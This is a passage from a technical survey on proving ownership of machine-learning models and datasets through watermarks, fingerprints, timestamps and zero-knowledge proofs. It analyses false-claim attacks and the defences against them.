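Liu and colleagues also tried to claim the model behind Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service that recognises facial features. They trained a model and two helpers on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity faces, and knew nothing about Amazon's architecture or training data. Amazon's service gave the listed wrong answers to 68% of their pictures, which exceeded even the strict thresholds of the five schemes in the table (2% to 59%). Dataset inference scored 99.9% under attack. It scored 0.0% when Liu and colleagues used it honestly, so Amazon had probably not trained on CelebA.

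The commitment cannot stop this because everything it certifies is true, including that the claimant chose the pictures before the rival's model existed. The claim relies on the false assumption that an independent model would not give the listed answers, and the date cannot be used to test that assumption.

### Triggers that a claimant cannot aim

A hash can stop the attack only if it covers the exact triggers. DAWN computes each wrong answer from a keyed hash of the picture, but first simplifies the picture so that small changes do not alter the hash. Without this step, a thief could detect the wrong answers by sending each picture twice with slight changes. But the simplification also lets a false claimant compute the answer first, then adjust the picture so that the accused model gives that answer. More than 88% of the adjusted pictures kept their hash, and the claimant can discard the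 rest.

Even if the hash depended on every pixel, so that changing one pixel produced a new answer, the claimant could still make many pictures on which its helper models agree and keep those for which the hash happened to give the same answer. With ten classes, about one picture in ten would match, so 1,000 pictures would yield about 100 triggers.

The hash has to cover the whole trigger set at once, as in Chain & Hash, where changing one question reselects every answer. With 100 triggers and ten classes, an independent model matches about ten answers, whatever pictures the claimant picked, and the chance of 65 or more matches is below 2<sup>−128</sup>. If a thief's changes would leave fewer than 65 correct answers, the lab can use more triggers. With 300, the judge can accept 120 matches, or 40%. In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the weakest known copy still gave 48% of Adi's answers.

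A multi-bit payload in the weights offers the same protection if a public generator expands a seed into the key and the payload is a hash of that key, because the claimant then cannot shape the key to suit models in general. Liu and colleagues consider marks in the weights too easy to remove, so they did not attack them.

They propose several other remedies. The judge could choose the triggers, as Xiong and colleagues' registration authority does, but then owners would have to involve the judge in every model they release, even if no dispute follows. The claimant could supply a cryptographic proof that it generated the triggers correctly. But for a watermark, this proof would not cover how the claimant picked the starting pictures, and for a fingerprint, it would have to include the training of the claimant's model, which would take far too much computation.

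Developers could also defend against false claims by training on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the false claim's score from 94.3% to 32.5%, which is still above the average threshold for Adi's scheme. It also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and such training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

The most practical remedy is for the judge to train several independent models and try the triggers on them. If all of them look stolen, the triggers are not evidence of theft. The claimant might learn to get around these models by bringing many disputes, so Liu and colleagues suggest limiting the number of disputes or charging for them. The test also depends on the timestamp, because without one the claimant could build triggers that fool only the accused's model.

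### Fingerprints with a chosen target

The hash defence does not work for fingerprints. A watermark owner can train the model to give whatever answers the hash selects, but a fingerprint owner does not change the model and instead searches for inputs that suit it. A forger does the same, so a hash that stops the forger also stops the owner.

*SELF* (2025) attacks HuRef, a fingerprint for language models, by evolving a string of input tokens over several generations until an unrelated model, Qwen1.5-7B, looks like a relative of Llama2-7B. Requiring a commitment to the tokens before Qwen's release would block this version of the attack, because the attacker needs Qwen to measure progress. *SWAP* (2025) considers an attacker who does register first and wants to claim other people's soft prompts, which are learned inputs that adapt the image-and-text model CLIP to a task.

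In *FIT-Print*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to how fingerprints are compared. Many methods check whether two models respond alike to some test pictures. A dishonest claimant can register unusually easy pictures, which every competent model classifies correctly and with high confidence. With ModelDiff, one such method, this cut the distance between unrelated dog-breed classifiers from 0.131 to 0.093, below the average of 0.108 for real copies. It worked less well against Zest, where the unrelated models remained further away than the average copy (0.114 against 0.095).

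FIT-Print instead requires the responses to encode a target that the owner registers in advance, such as a logo of 16 × 16 black and white pixels. The simpler of its two versions uses 256 pairs of pictures, one pair per bit, with an ordinary picture and a slightly altered one in each pair. The bit is 1 if the model's outputs for the two pictures have a cosine similarity of at least 0.924 (identical outputs have 1), and 0 otherwise. The owner adjusts the altered pictures until its model's outputs produce the logo, then registers the model, the pictures and the logo with a timestamp. The judge accepts a claim if at most 31.6% of the bits are wrong. Random bits would pass this test about once in a billion tries.

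The method recognised all 48 copies that Shao and colleagues made by fine-tuning, pruning, extraction and similar means, with at most 22.7% of the bits wrong in any copy. It flagged none of the 144 independent models, whereas the fingerprinting method IPGuard flagged 30.6% of them. Shao and colleagues then simulated a dishonest claimant by adjusting the pictures on independent models as well, and the error rates on other independent models hardly changed.

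Nobody seems to have published an attack on FIT-Print, but the simpler version has a weakness that this test did not check. A claimant can register 256 pairs in which both pictures are the same. Every classifier then responds identically to both, so every bit is 1. If the claimant's logo has no more than 80 zeros, at most 31.3% of the bits are wrong, and every classifier is judged a copy. Faint noise on one picture in each pair would hide the trick, because genuine pairs also differ only faintly. The judge would have to require a logo with as many zeros as ones, and even then the claimant could use transferable adversarial examples for the zeros.

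The one-in-a-billion figure is also unreliable. Shao and colleagues' proof assumes that a claimant who has not seen the rival's model can only guess each bit, but Liu and colleagues' claimants had not seen it either. Even without an attack, when the model returned only its top label, independent models got 36.9% of the bits wrong on average, well below the 50% expected from guessing. If each bit is wrong with that probability, independently of the others, about one innocent model in 28 would pass the 31.6% threshold. Shao and colleagues saw no false alarms in that test, and acknowledge that they have no formal proof of resistance to false claims. Trying the registered pictures on a few independent models would expose the identical pairs.

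### What a timestamp costs

Li and colleagues write that dataset owners rarely use timestamps because of "prohibitive costs and operational complexity", though they give no figures. The timestamp itself seems to require too little computation and data transfer to be a serious obstacle. The lab sends the service only 32 bytes, however large the model is, and hashing a 100-gigabyte model takes under two minutes at one gigabyte per second.

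A service can also timestamp many commitments together. It hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains, and records only that hash in a blockchain. To prove that its commitment was among a million, the lab keeps 20 other hashes, or 640 bytes. OpenTimestamps does this for free with the Bitcoin blockchain.

The operational burden is larger. The lab has to repeat the procedure for every release and store the key and the exact file for years, since a single changed byte makes the commitment impossible to open. Liu and colleagues also point out that someone has to trust the timestamp service or the blockchain. FIT-Print requires more trust, because owners hand over the model and the pictures. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that no institution exists yet to receive them, and suggest that patent offices or AI regulators take on the task. Whoever did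 so would hold a collection of unreleased models worth stealing, whereas a timestamp service receives only hashes.

In the European Union, the eIDAS regulation of 2014 bars courts from rejecting a timestamp as evidence merely because it is electronic. If the timestamp comes from a provider with official "qualified" status, the court presumes that the date is accurate and that nobody has altered the data, so the rival would have to prove otherwise. A 2024 amendment extends a similar presumption to the order of entries in qualified electronic ledgers. Bitcoin has no qualified provider, so a lab that relied on it would have to convince the court that the record is reliable.

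### When the earliest claimant is not the owner

The legal presumption covers the date and the data, but not who trained the model. Suppose an engineer copies the lab's unmarked model in January, and the lab marks it and commits in March. Under Uchida's scheme, the engineer can solve for a key that extracts their own name from the copied weights and register it immediately. Embedding the lab's mark changes the weights only a little, so the engineer's key will probably work on the lab's release too, and the engineer has the earlier date.

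A payload hashed from the key makes this much harder. The engineer can no longer solve for a key, so they have to train a mark into their copy, and neither the lab's registered file nor its release will contain that mark. If the engineer stole the marked model, their file will also contain the lab's mark. The judge should therefore try each side's key on both registered files before looking at the dates. This does not help if the engineer took the unmarked model and each side then marked its own version, since neither file contains the other's mark. The lab can make such a theft less useful by timestamping hashes of its partly trained models during training, before many people have access to them.

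Even an undisputed match leaves legal questions open. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025), which watermarks models that process graphs such as molecules, warns that passing a watermark test does not by itself establish legal title, copying or a breach of licence.

A date also does not show how many other commitments the claimant made. Because a commitment hides its contents, a claimant can register thousands of keys and open only the one that happens to fit. Timestamping in bulk makes this almost free. About one wrong key in 1,300 passes HDMark's threshold, so a claimant with 1,000 registered keys has a 54% chance of matching any given model. With MeMark's threshold, 10,000 keys and 100 released models give a 61% chance of at least one match.

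A registry can show how many commitments each claimant has made, so that the judge can raise the threshold accordingly. The graph-network paper sets a threshold that allows one false match in a million tests, and it requires the owner to fix any rule for several keys before looking at the suspect model. But a claimant can hide the number of commitments by registering through several companies. A longer payload makes this count unnecessary. With 256 bits and at most 29 errors allowed, a claimant who registered a billion keys and tried them on a million models would have only about a 2<sup>−79</sup> chance of a false match.

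## Can an owner prove a watermark is present without revealing it?

A lab that opens a commitment has to show the judge its watermark key. In Riaño and colleagues' MeMark, for instance, the judge runs the secret input through the disputed model and inspects the chosen neurons, and so learns the whole key. The judge is rarely the only person who sees the key, since the rival's experts will want to check it too. Anyone who knows the key knows which weights or triggers to attack, so even if the lab wins its first case, the next thief may have already removed the mark.

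Adi and colleagues described this problem in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018). They call a watermark publicly verifiable if the owner can use the same key in any number of disputes, even in front of people who might leak what they see. One partial solution is to train several trigger sets into the model and use up one per dispute, but adding too many lowers the model's accuracy.

*Knowledge-Free Black-Box Watermark and Ownership Proof for Image Classification Neural Networks* (Li and Wang, 2022) uses a chain of hashes so that one key can serve in more than one dispute. The owner computes a series of codes from the key, starting with the last two and making each earlier code a hash of the two after it. A public function turns every code into a trigger picture and a label. In the first dispute, the owner reveals the first *K* codes, and the judge checks the hash links between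 them and whether the model gives the right labels. Working out the next code from these would mean inverting the hash.

If an eavesdropper presents the revealed codes as their own, the owner can answer by revealing one more. Li and Wang conclude that a chain of *N* codes survives at least *N* − *K* leaks. But a thief may train the model to forget the revealed triggers, and the owner then needs *K* fresh ones. With 1,000 codes and 50 revealed per dispute, the chain would then last for 20 disputes rather than 950. The judge also accepts pictures that differ slightly from those the public function produces, so a false claimant has room to adjust each picture until the model returns the required label.

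An owner can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a watermark is present without revealing it, so the same watermark can be used in later proofs. Adi and colleagues sketched such a proof in 2018, and Sheybani, Ghodsi and colleagues built the first complete system, *ZKROWNN*, in 2023.

### From a check to a list of equations

The lab first rewrites the check as an arithmetic circuit, a list of equations that use only addition and multiplication of whole numbers modulo a large prime *p*. Some of the numbers are public and the rest are private. The proof convinces the judge that the lab knows private numbers that satisfy every equation.

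Suppose the model has public weights (1, −2, 2, 1) and the lab's private key row is (2, 0, 1, 1). Multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products gives 5, which is not negative, so the bit is 1. Four multiplications and an addition produce the sum, but the lab must also show that it is not negative. The proof uses arithmetic modulo a prime *p*, which has no negative numbers, so −5 becomes *p* − 5. The lab therefore shows that the sum is small enough to fit in eight binary digits. It writes 5 as 00000101 and adds the equation *d*(1 − *d*) = 0 for each digit *d*, which only 0 and 1 satisfy. Another equation requires the digits, weighted by 128, 64 and so on down to 1, to add up to the sum. If the sum were −5, no eight digits would work, because *p* − 5 has about 254 binary digits.

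Weights have fractional parts, so the lab multiplies them by a large constant and drops any fraction that remains. This can flip a bit whose sum is almost zero, but training pushes a marked model's sums well away from zero.

### How ZKROWNN reads a mark

ZKROWNN proves that a model contains a DeepSigns watermark. DeepSigns, published in 2019, hides the payload in a layer's activations, the numbers the layer passes on when the model processes an input. The owner chooses a secret projection matrix and secret triggers from the training data, then fine-tunes the model until the layer's average activations on the triggers encode the payload.

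In ZKROWNN's circuit, the disputed model's weights and the highest acceptable bit error rate are public. The triggers, the matrix and the payload are private. The circuit does the following:

1. It runs the model on the triggers as far as the marked layer.
2. It averages the activations over the triggers.
3. It multiplies the averages by the projection matrix, which has one column per payload bit, and applies a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
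4. It turns every result of at least 0.5 into a 1 and the others into a 0.
5. It compares these bits with the payload and checks the error rate.

Addition and multiplication cannot express a sigmoid exactly, so Sheybani and colleagues approximate it with a polynomial of degree nine. They could have left out the approximation, because the sigmoid and the polynomial both exceed 0.5 exactly when their input is positive. Each bit therefore depends only on the sign of a sum, as in Uchida's scheme.

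They tested two small image classifiers on a desktop computer, each with a 32-bit payload in its first hidden layer:

| | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | 2,093,648 | 590,624 |
| Setup | 68.4 s | 32.4 s |
| Key for making proofs | 280 MB | 117 MB |
| Making the proof | 45.1 s | 11.2 s |
| Proof | 127 bytes | 127 bytes |
| Key for checking proofs | 16 MB | 35 KB |
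| Checking the proof | 29.4 ms | 1 ms |

The judge's work is trivial, and the lab's is modest because these proofs cover so little. The circuit stops at the first layer, which has about 400,000 weights in the digit classifier and fewer than 1,000 in the other classifier. Each trigger needs one multiplication per weight, so the digit circuit can fit only about five triggers. DeepSigns uses 1% of the training data as triggers, which is 600 pictures for MNIST. At the same speed, a proof with 600 triggers would take well over an hour.

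### A statement that is true of every model

A sound proof system stops people from proving false statements, but the statement ZKROWNN proves is true of every model. It says that there exist triggers, a matrix and a payload for which the model yields that payload. So a rival could pick any pictures and any matrix, and declare the 32 bits that come out to be its payload. The error rate would be zero and the proof valid.

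Making the payload public would not help much. Each bit has its own column of the matrix, so the rival could solve for a matrix that gives any message, as it can solve for a key in Uchida's scheme. Here the judge also cannot look at the matrix.

Sheybani and colleagues rule out the attack by assuming that the prover is "semihonest", meaning that it follows the protocol. But in an ownership dispute, the judge has to decide whether the claimant is honest.

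The design has other gaps. The public values don't include the claimant's identity, so anyone who obtains the 127-byte proof can present it to another judge as their own. Sheybani and colleagues list the marked layer as private, but the judge has to know the circuit, which reveals the layer by stopping there. Because they ran short of memory for the digit classifier, they computed part of the first multiplication in advance and entered the results as private inputs. They explain that this leaks nothing, but unless some equation ties those results to the weights, a dishonest prover could enter different ones.

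*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* had already addressed the free choice of key in 2018 by requiring the owner to publish a verification key before anyone checks a model. This key is a commitment to the triggers and their answers. In *Provable Watermark Extraction* (2025), Bagad, Domb and colleagues took the same precaution for Stable Signature, a watermark for generated images. A private neural network reads this watermark, and a prover who could freely choose the network's weights could make it find a mark in anything. So the owner publishes a commitment to the weights along with the watermarking system, and the proof covers that commitment.

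### What the lab should prove instead

Before releasing its model, the lab should publish and timestamp a commitment *c*. In a dispute it should then prove that it knows a key *K* and some random digits *r* for which all of these hold:

- *c* is the hash of *K*, *r*, the lab's name and the release.
- The payload is the hash of *K*.
- The disputed model, read with *K*, gives the payload with at most *t* errors.

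The judge sees *c*, the name, the release, *t* and a hash of the disputed file, and learns nothing about *K* except that the three statements are true.

The dated commitment defeats a rival who first saw the weights after their release. The hashed payload, which Yao and colleagues also require in NeuralMark, defeats an engineer who copied the unmarked model, solved for a key and registered it before the lab did. The name prevents other people from reusing the proof. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* recommends that the commitment also fix the decoder, the threshold and its calibration procedure, which here means fixing the circuit in advance. For a trigger watermark, the second condition is that a hash of the whole trigger set selects the answers.

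Hashing inside a circuit takes many equations if the hash function shuffles individual bits, as SHA-256 does, because each bit needs its own equations. *PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) uses functions such as Poseidon, which mostly add and multiply whole numbers modulo *p*. At ZKROWNN's speed of about 20 microseconds per equation, reading 256 bits with Uchida's key of 147,456 entries would take about three seconds. Hashing the key, at 16 bits per entry, would add roughly a minute and a half with Poseidon and 40 minutes with SHA-256. The lab therefore has to consider the proof when it chooses a hash for its commitment, years before any dispute. NeuralMark's filter would add more work, because the key determines which weights carry the mark. To hide them, the circuit has to process every weight in the layer, not just the sixteenth that the filter keeps.

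Secrecy also prevents the judge from testing the claimant's triggers on independent models, which is the best practical defence against false claims. The judge can instead choose several unrelated models and require the claimant to prove, under the same commitment, how many bits match in each. An honest claimant's key will match about half the bits in each.

The judge should not freely allow such proofs on altered copies of the disputed model, because a thief could use each one to learn whether the latest change had destroyed the mark. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows for text watermarks that exact feedback from a detector also helps forgers, who can assemble a text that passes detection without knowing the key.

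### What soundness depends on

ZKROWNN uses Groth16, a proof system from 2016 with very small proofs. Groth16 requires a trusted setup, in which someone uses secret random numbers to generate the keys for making and checking proofs, then destroys the numbers. Anyone who kept them could forge a proof of a false statement, so the lab cannot run the setup. Sheybani and colleagues assign it to a trusted third party or to the verifier. If the verifier is a judge, the proof will not convince an appeal court that suspects the judge. It is safer to have several parties contribute secrets in turn, which works as long as at least one of them destroys their share.

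A Groth16 setup also works for only one circuit. Sheybani and colleagues treat it as a one-time step, which is right for copies that share an architecture, but if a thief changes the layers before the mark, the proof needs a new setup. PlonK, another proof system, reuses a single setup for all circuits up to a given size. Spartan, which Duan and colleagues use for longer texts, needs no trusted setup.

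Groth16 and PlonK represent secret numbers as points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a number is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to solve the discrete logarithm problem, which is to recover the number from the result. To check products of hidden numbers, the judge uses a pairing, a function that maps two points to an element of a larger finite field. The pairing also gives attackers a second way to recover the numbers, because the known discrete logarithm algorithms are better in that field than on the curve.

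Sheybani and colleagues credit their curve, BN128, with 128 bits of security, meaning that an attack would take about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. Duan and colleagues, who call the same curve BN254, estimate about 100 bits, citing an improved attack from 2016. A machine performing 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second would need about 40,000 years to complete 2<sup>100</sup> steps, so a forger would look for an easier way. A large quantum computer could break the curve quickly and forge new proofs, but it could not extract the lab's key from an old Groth16 proof, because that proof's secrecy doesn't depend on any problem being hard to solve.

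Faulty circuits are a more likely source of trouble. If the designer forgot the equation *d*(1 − *d*) = 0 in the example above, the prover could enter *p* − 5 as the last "digit" and pass −5 off as positive. The proof would be valid and look like any other, so an expert has to read the circuit before the judge relies on it.

### Proofs about text and pictures

Much of the work since 2025 proves that a model's outputs contain a watermark. PVMark does this for green-list watermarks. For each token, its circuit hashes the key with the previous and current tokens and counts the current token as green if the hash falls in the lowest quarter of the range. The text and the total number of green tokens are public, and the key is private. The usual scheme picks green tokens by shuffling the vocabulary, which is hard to express in equations. PVMark uses the hash test instead, so its proof works only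 for text generated with its variant.

Duan and colleagues reduce the computation by folding, which means splitting the text into chunks and merging the chunks' equations into one set, so they have to prove only that set and the merging steps. For 2,000 tokens, setup and proof together took about 30 seconds for a simple green-list watermark and 175 seconds for SynthID-Text, Google's scheme. For a text of 1,920 tokens carrying a 24-bit payload, setup took 13 seconds and the proof took 62. Checking the proof never took more than two seconds.

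The owner publishes a hash of the key beforehand, but the algorithm Duan and colleagues print contains no equation linking the key in the proof to that hash. Without that equation, a claimant could try keys on a stranger's essay until it looked watermarked. If unmarked text passes one time in 100,000, this would take about 20 million hashes for a 200-token essay, which takes minutes. Adding one hash to the circuit would fix this. Duan and colleagues also say that a detected mark and a valid proof confirm that the accused illegally possesses the model, but the text could have come from a paying customer of the lab.

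VOW keeps the text private as well as the key. An organisation checking its own documents sends the watermark's operator scrambled queries, and the operator returns the results with a proof that it used the key fixed in a signed public record. The operator can refuse to answer but cannot return a wrong result without being detected. Luan and colleagues detected 99.4% of marked 200-token texts and wrongly flagged six of a million unmarked ones.

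*PP-Mark* (Ko and Kim, October 2026) marks images by adjusting the random noise from which an image generator starts. A hash of the prompt, random seed, model name, resolution and a secret key gives a public value *b*, which determines the adjustment at 1,000 positions. To check an image, the judge runs the generator backwards to estimate the starting noise and scores how well it fits the pattern from *b*. A separate proof shows that the producer knows the key behind *b* and committed to noise correctly computed from *b*. The proof checks 32 positions, chosen by a hash whose input includes the image. If 125 of the 1,000 positions were wrong, this sample would miss them all 1.3% of the time.

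One of their experiments tested forgery with and without the proof. An attacker who could sign a picture's metadata but did not know the key tried 10,000 random values of *b* on each of 100 unmarked pictures. About 0.7% of random values pass the score test, so the attacker found a passing value for every picture. When the judge also required the proof, all 100 forgeries failed.

But a forger with their own key could still claim someone else's picture. The proof does not compare the committed noise with the picture, which enters only as a hash. The forger could try new seeds until *b* happened to fit the picture, which takes about 140 tries, and then truthfully prove everything the circuit requires. Ko and Kim's theorem rules this out only by assuming that the judge fixes *b* independently of the picture; the proof itself does not prevent it. A higher threshold would also help. The judge accepts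 scores above 2.47, while the lowest score among 100 marked pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 was 17.4. With a threshold of 10, the search would take more than 10<sup>22</sup> tries if unmarked scores follow a normal distribution.

Ko and Kim report the cost of their proof in several systems, though the versions differ in more than the proof system, and the 17.0 seconds is a projection:

| Proof system | Time to make | Size |
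|---|---|---|
| SP1, version 6.3.1 | 17.0 s | 2.81 MB |
| SP1, version 5 | 48.6 s | 40.7 MB |
| RISC0 | 180.9 s | 40.5 MB |
| PLONK | 312.7 s | 3,874 bytes |
| Groth16 | 438.4 s | 1,499 bytes |

The smallest proofs took the longest to make. A court can easily store three megabytes, so an owner in a dispute has little reason to spend the extra time making a smaller proof.

They also point out that such a proof is unnecessary for showing that a picture is unchanged since a trusted producer released it, because an ordinary signature on its hash is simpler and better. The same applies to model files. The lab needs a watermark only because a thief alters the file, which makes the signature useless.

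Other 2025 and 2026 systems follow the same pattern. Bagad and colleagues needed 5.4 minutes to prove that their nine-layer network had read the mark in a 128 × 128 pixel image. Si, Lin and Chen (2026), in *TIM*, hide the seed and positions of an image watermark from whoever checks it. Jandali, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications*, report that proofs for RoSeMary, a watermark for code written by language models, take under a second to produce and 120 milliseconds to check.

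### Marks inside large models

Nobody seems to have published a zero-knowledge proof that a watermark can be extracted from the weights or activations of a large language model. Jandali and colleagues, who include two of ZKROWNN's designers, wrote in 2025 that its components could "potentially" be extended to such models.

ZKROWNN's method would be slow for a model with eight billion weights and 32 layers because it has to run the model. Passing one token through one layer requires about 250 million multiplications, which would take more than an hour at ZKROWNN's speed. There are faster ways to prove a model's computations, and they also matter for proofs of training.

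A mark read directly from the weights avoids this problem. If the rival has published its model, the judge can take the relevant weights from the file, and the proof has to cover only their multiplication by the secret key. Reading a 1,024-bit payload from 4,096 weights takes 4.2 million multiplications, however large the rest of the model is. At ZKROWNN's speed, proving them would take about a minute and a half, plus the time to hash the key. PVMark's techniques apply directly, since this proof also consists of hashes, comparisons and a count.

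The drawback is that anyone who checks the proof, including the judge, learns which weights to attack. To hide the mark among all eight billion weights, the circuit would have to process every one. At ZKROWNN's rates, that would require almost two days of computing and a proving key of about 1.6 terabytes.

### When the accused keeps its weights

Most of these proofs assume that the judge has the object in dispute, but a rival that only sells access to a chatbot can withhold the weights. The judge could instead use a commitment to the weights, and proofs of this kind exist. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) concerns the training of language models, and its public statement contains only a commitment to the weights. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2025) study proofs that a company ran a committed model correctly, which also hide the model's architecture.

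But whoever makes the proof must know all the private inputs. The lab knows the key and the rival knows the weights, so neither can make the proof alone. A court could order the rival to give its weights to a neutral expert, who would also receive the lab's key. The two sides could instead use secure multi-party computation, which Jandali and colleagues review. It lets several parties compute a result from their private inputs while each learns only the result. Watermarks read from the weights suit this method because the parties only have to multiply, add and compare.

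Either way, the rival could commit to the weights of a clean model while its chatbot runs the copied one. The judge needs evidence that the committed weights produce the chatbot's answers. For instance, the expert could run the committed model on questions the judge has already put to the chatbot and compare the answers. Cryptography cannot force the rival to commit to any weights, so if it refuses, the judge has to rely on legal powers.

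Testing for triggers doesn't require the rival's weights, but the rival's servers receive every question, so a later proof alone cannot keep the triggers secret. The lab could give the judge 10,000 plain-English questions, 100 of them triggers. The judge would put them to the rival's model and record the replies, and the lab would prove that the triggers in its commitment are on the list and drew the preset answers. The rival would not know which questions to block, but it could look for ones its model answers strangely.

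## Can a dataset carry a watermark strong enough to identify its owner?

The lab in the running example also published a dataset. It may want to prove that a file on someone's website is a copy of that dataset, or that the rival trained a chatbot on it. A copy of a dataset can hold a message of several hundred bits, which is enough to identify the lab and to withstand a key search. Recovering a message from a model trained on the data is much harder, because the mark has to survive training and the lab usually sees only the model's answers.

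### Reading a message from a copy

Software can hide bits in a single picture, but the more bits it hides, the more of them come back wrong. Ranjbar Alvar, Akbari and colleagues (2024), in *AMUSE*, get around this by spreading one message over many pictures. The owner does the following:

1. Split the message into *N* chunks.
2. List every combination of *N* − *K* chunks, so that each combination leaves out *K* of them.
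3. Number the combinations and put each number, in binary, in front of its chunks.
4. Hide one numbered combination in each picture, starting the list again when it runs out.

With *N* = 5, a 30-bit message is split into five six-bit chunks. If *K* = 3, each picture carries two chunks plus four bits that identify which of the ten possible pairs they are, so it holds 16 bits instead of 30. If *K* = 4, each picture carries one chunk plus three bits that identify it, for a total of nine bits. To recover the message, the owner reads every picture, groups the chunks by their identifying bits and takes a majority vote on each bit of the message.

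Ranjbar Alvar and colleagues tested this on 100 ImageNet pictures with HiDDeN, a neural network that hides bits in images. A higher PSNR means the marked pictures are closer to the originals.

| Bits hidden in each picture | Bits read correctly | Messages read without any error | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 (the whole message) | 89.33% | 0% | 31.78 |
| 16 | 99.67% | 90% | 32.95 |
| 9 | 100% | 100% | 33.71 |

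The method also works for longer messages. With DCT-DWT, an older technique, at its least visible setting, splitting a 300-bit message raised the share of correct bits from 69.50% to 97.55%. With only seven or eight bits wrong, the chance of an accidental match is about 2<sup>−250</sup>. In practice, the owner would need a more robust technique, because DCT-DWT marks vanish if anyone alters the pictures at all.

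A thief who republishes only part of the dataset might leave out every picture that holds a particular chunk. In the worst case, the republished part could contain *K*/*N* of the pictures (80% with nine bits each) and still lack that chunk. But the thief does not know which picture holds which chunk, and 20 pictures drawn at random from the 100 would include all five chunks about 97% of the time.

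A 300-bit message can hold a 256-bit hash of the owner's name and watermark key. The owner still needs a timestamp, since a thief can add a second message to the same pictures. AMUSE suits online data markets, where a buyer may resell the data it bought, but it does not help against a rival that keeps its training data private.

### What hashes and authentication codes add

If the copy is exact, a hash identifies it without any watermark. A timestamped hash of the dataset proves that the lab had those files on a certain date, though not that the lab created them. A thief can avoid a match by recompressing the pictures. If the lab hashes each picture separately and timestamps the combined result, every picture the thief left unchanged still matches.

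A message authentication code is a short tag computed from a file and a secret key. Nobody without the key can compute the right tag for an altered file. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that releases frames from dashboard cameras. The company publishes a SHA-256 hash of the dataset and computes a tag for each frame from the frame's identifier and pixels. It uses one key for its watermark and another for the tags, so someone who steals the watermark key can watermark a new picture but cannot compute a valid tag for it.

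These tags work well between a company and its customers but less well in court, because the same key creates and checks them. A judge would need the key to check a tag, and could not rule out that the company had created it only recently. A timestamped digital signature would avoid both problems.

Hashes, tags and signatures all compare files, but a trained model contains only weights, which millions of examples shaped together. These methods therefore can't show that a model was trained on the dataset, though they can show that the marked dataset and its key are older than the rival's model. Only the trainer could prove directly which files went into training.

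### Secret questions with random answers

*DWBench* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares 25 watermarks for image datasets under the same conditions and groups them by how the owner tests a suspect model. For fifteen of them, the owner checks the model's behaviour, usually by testing whether a trigger changes its answers. For the other ten, the owner looks for the mark itself in the model's output, and only five of those ten carry more than one bit.

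All ten work only on image generators. Ren and colleagues explain that a classifier returns only a list of class probabilities, which cannot contain a message of the owner's choosing. That is true of a single answer. Ten preset answers from a thousand classes would together encode about 100 bits, but it is difficult to get the model to learn them all.

Bouaziz, Usunier and El Mhamdi (2025), in *Data Taggants*, came fairly close. (A taggant is a substance that manufacturers add to a material to make it traceable.) Their method has four steps:

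1. The owner generates secret key pictures in which every pixel is random, and draws a class at random for each.
2. It trains its own model on the dataset and works out how training on each key picture would change the weights.
3. It takes ordinary pictures that already belong to the drawn class and changes them faintly, until training on them would push the weights in nearly the same direction. No pixel moves by more than 16 of 255 brightness levels, and the labels stay correct.
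4. It publishes the dataset with the changed pictures and keeps the key pictures to itself.

The rival never sees the key pictures, but its model learns something about them anyway. The owner later submits them and counts how often the preset class is among the model's top *k* answers. If there are *C* classes, a model that never saw the marked data succeeds on each key with probability *k*/*C*, because the owner drew the class at random. The chance of at least *m* successes with *K* keys is therefore

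*p* = Σ<sub>*z*=*m*…*K*</sub> C(*K*, *z*) (*k*/*C*)<sup>*z*</sup> (1 − *k*/*C*)<sup>*K*−*z*</sup>,

where C(*K*, *z*) counts combinations, as before. The formula needs no measurements of unmarked models. Earlier backdoor tests assume that a trigger barely affects an innocent model, and Bouaziz and colleagues point out that nobody had justified the thresholds.

The researchers marked 0.1% of ImageNet, about 1,300 pictures, with ten keys, and trained four new models on the marked dataset. They checked each model's top ten answers out of 1,000 classes, so an innocent model has a 1% chance of matching each key. The models matched 87.5% of the keys on average, and the reported spread implies that three of them matched nine and one matched eight. An innocent model would match nine with a probability of about 10<sup>−17</sup>. The paper's headline figure of 10<sup>−59</sup> combines the four models,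 whereas a judge would normally have one. Average accuracy was 64.2% with and without the marks.

The proposed rule for an accusation requires far fewer matches than in these results. Two out of ten are enough, which gives a false-positive rate of 0.4%, so a forger would need to try only about 230 sets of keys to find one that passes. Bouaziz and colleagues also generated 20 keys and kept the ten that were easiest to embed. This selection could raise the false-positive rate to at most 1.7%, though it hardly matters when nine keys match.

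Even ten matches out of ten would have a probability of only 2<sup>−66</sup> by chance. If the model learned every additional key as well as the first ten, 22 matches from 26 keys would bring the probability below 2<sup>−128</sup>. The owner needs many more keys after wrongly guessing how the rival will crop, blend or recolour pictures during training. The share of matching keys fell to 32.5% for one such mismatch and 15% for the reverse, so the owner would need roughly 100 or 320 keys. With about 130 marked pictures per key, as in the experiment, that is 1% or 3% of ImageNet, and nobody seems to have tested whether a model can learn so many keys.

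As with other triggers, the judge should require the classes to come from a hash of the whole key set. Otherwise a dishonest claimant could pick the classes that models tend to assign to images of pure noise.

### The same idea for text

*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to language models. The secret is a prompt of random tokens with a random answer, and neither appears in the training data. Words, unlike pixels, can't be changed slightly, so the owner optimises the probability of each token at each position in a passage and then samples a passage from those probabilities. The owner scatters such passages through the dataset.

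The owner checks whether each token of the secret answer is among the model's 20 most likely, out of a vocabulary of 49,136. A model not trained on the dataset would pass by chance about once in 2,460 tries per token. With four secrets, five-token answers and less than 0.005% of the training tokens altered, the reported *p*-value was below 10<sup>−55</sup>, or about 2<sup>−183</sup>. If the answers were bound by a hash, a *p*-value this low would make a key search infeasible.

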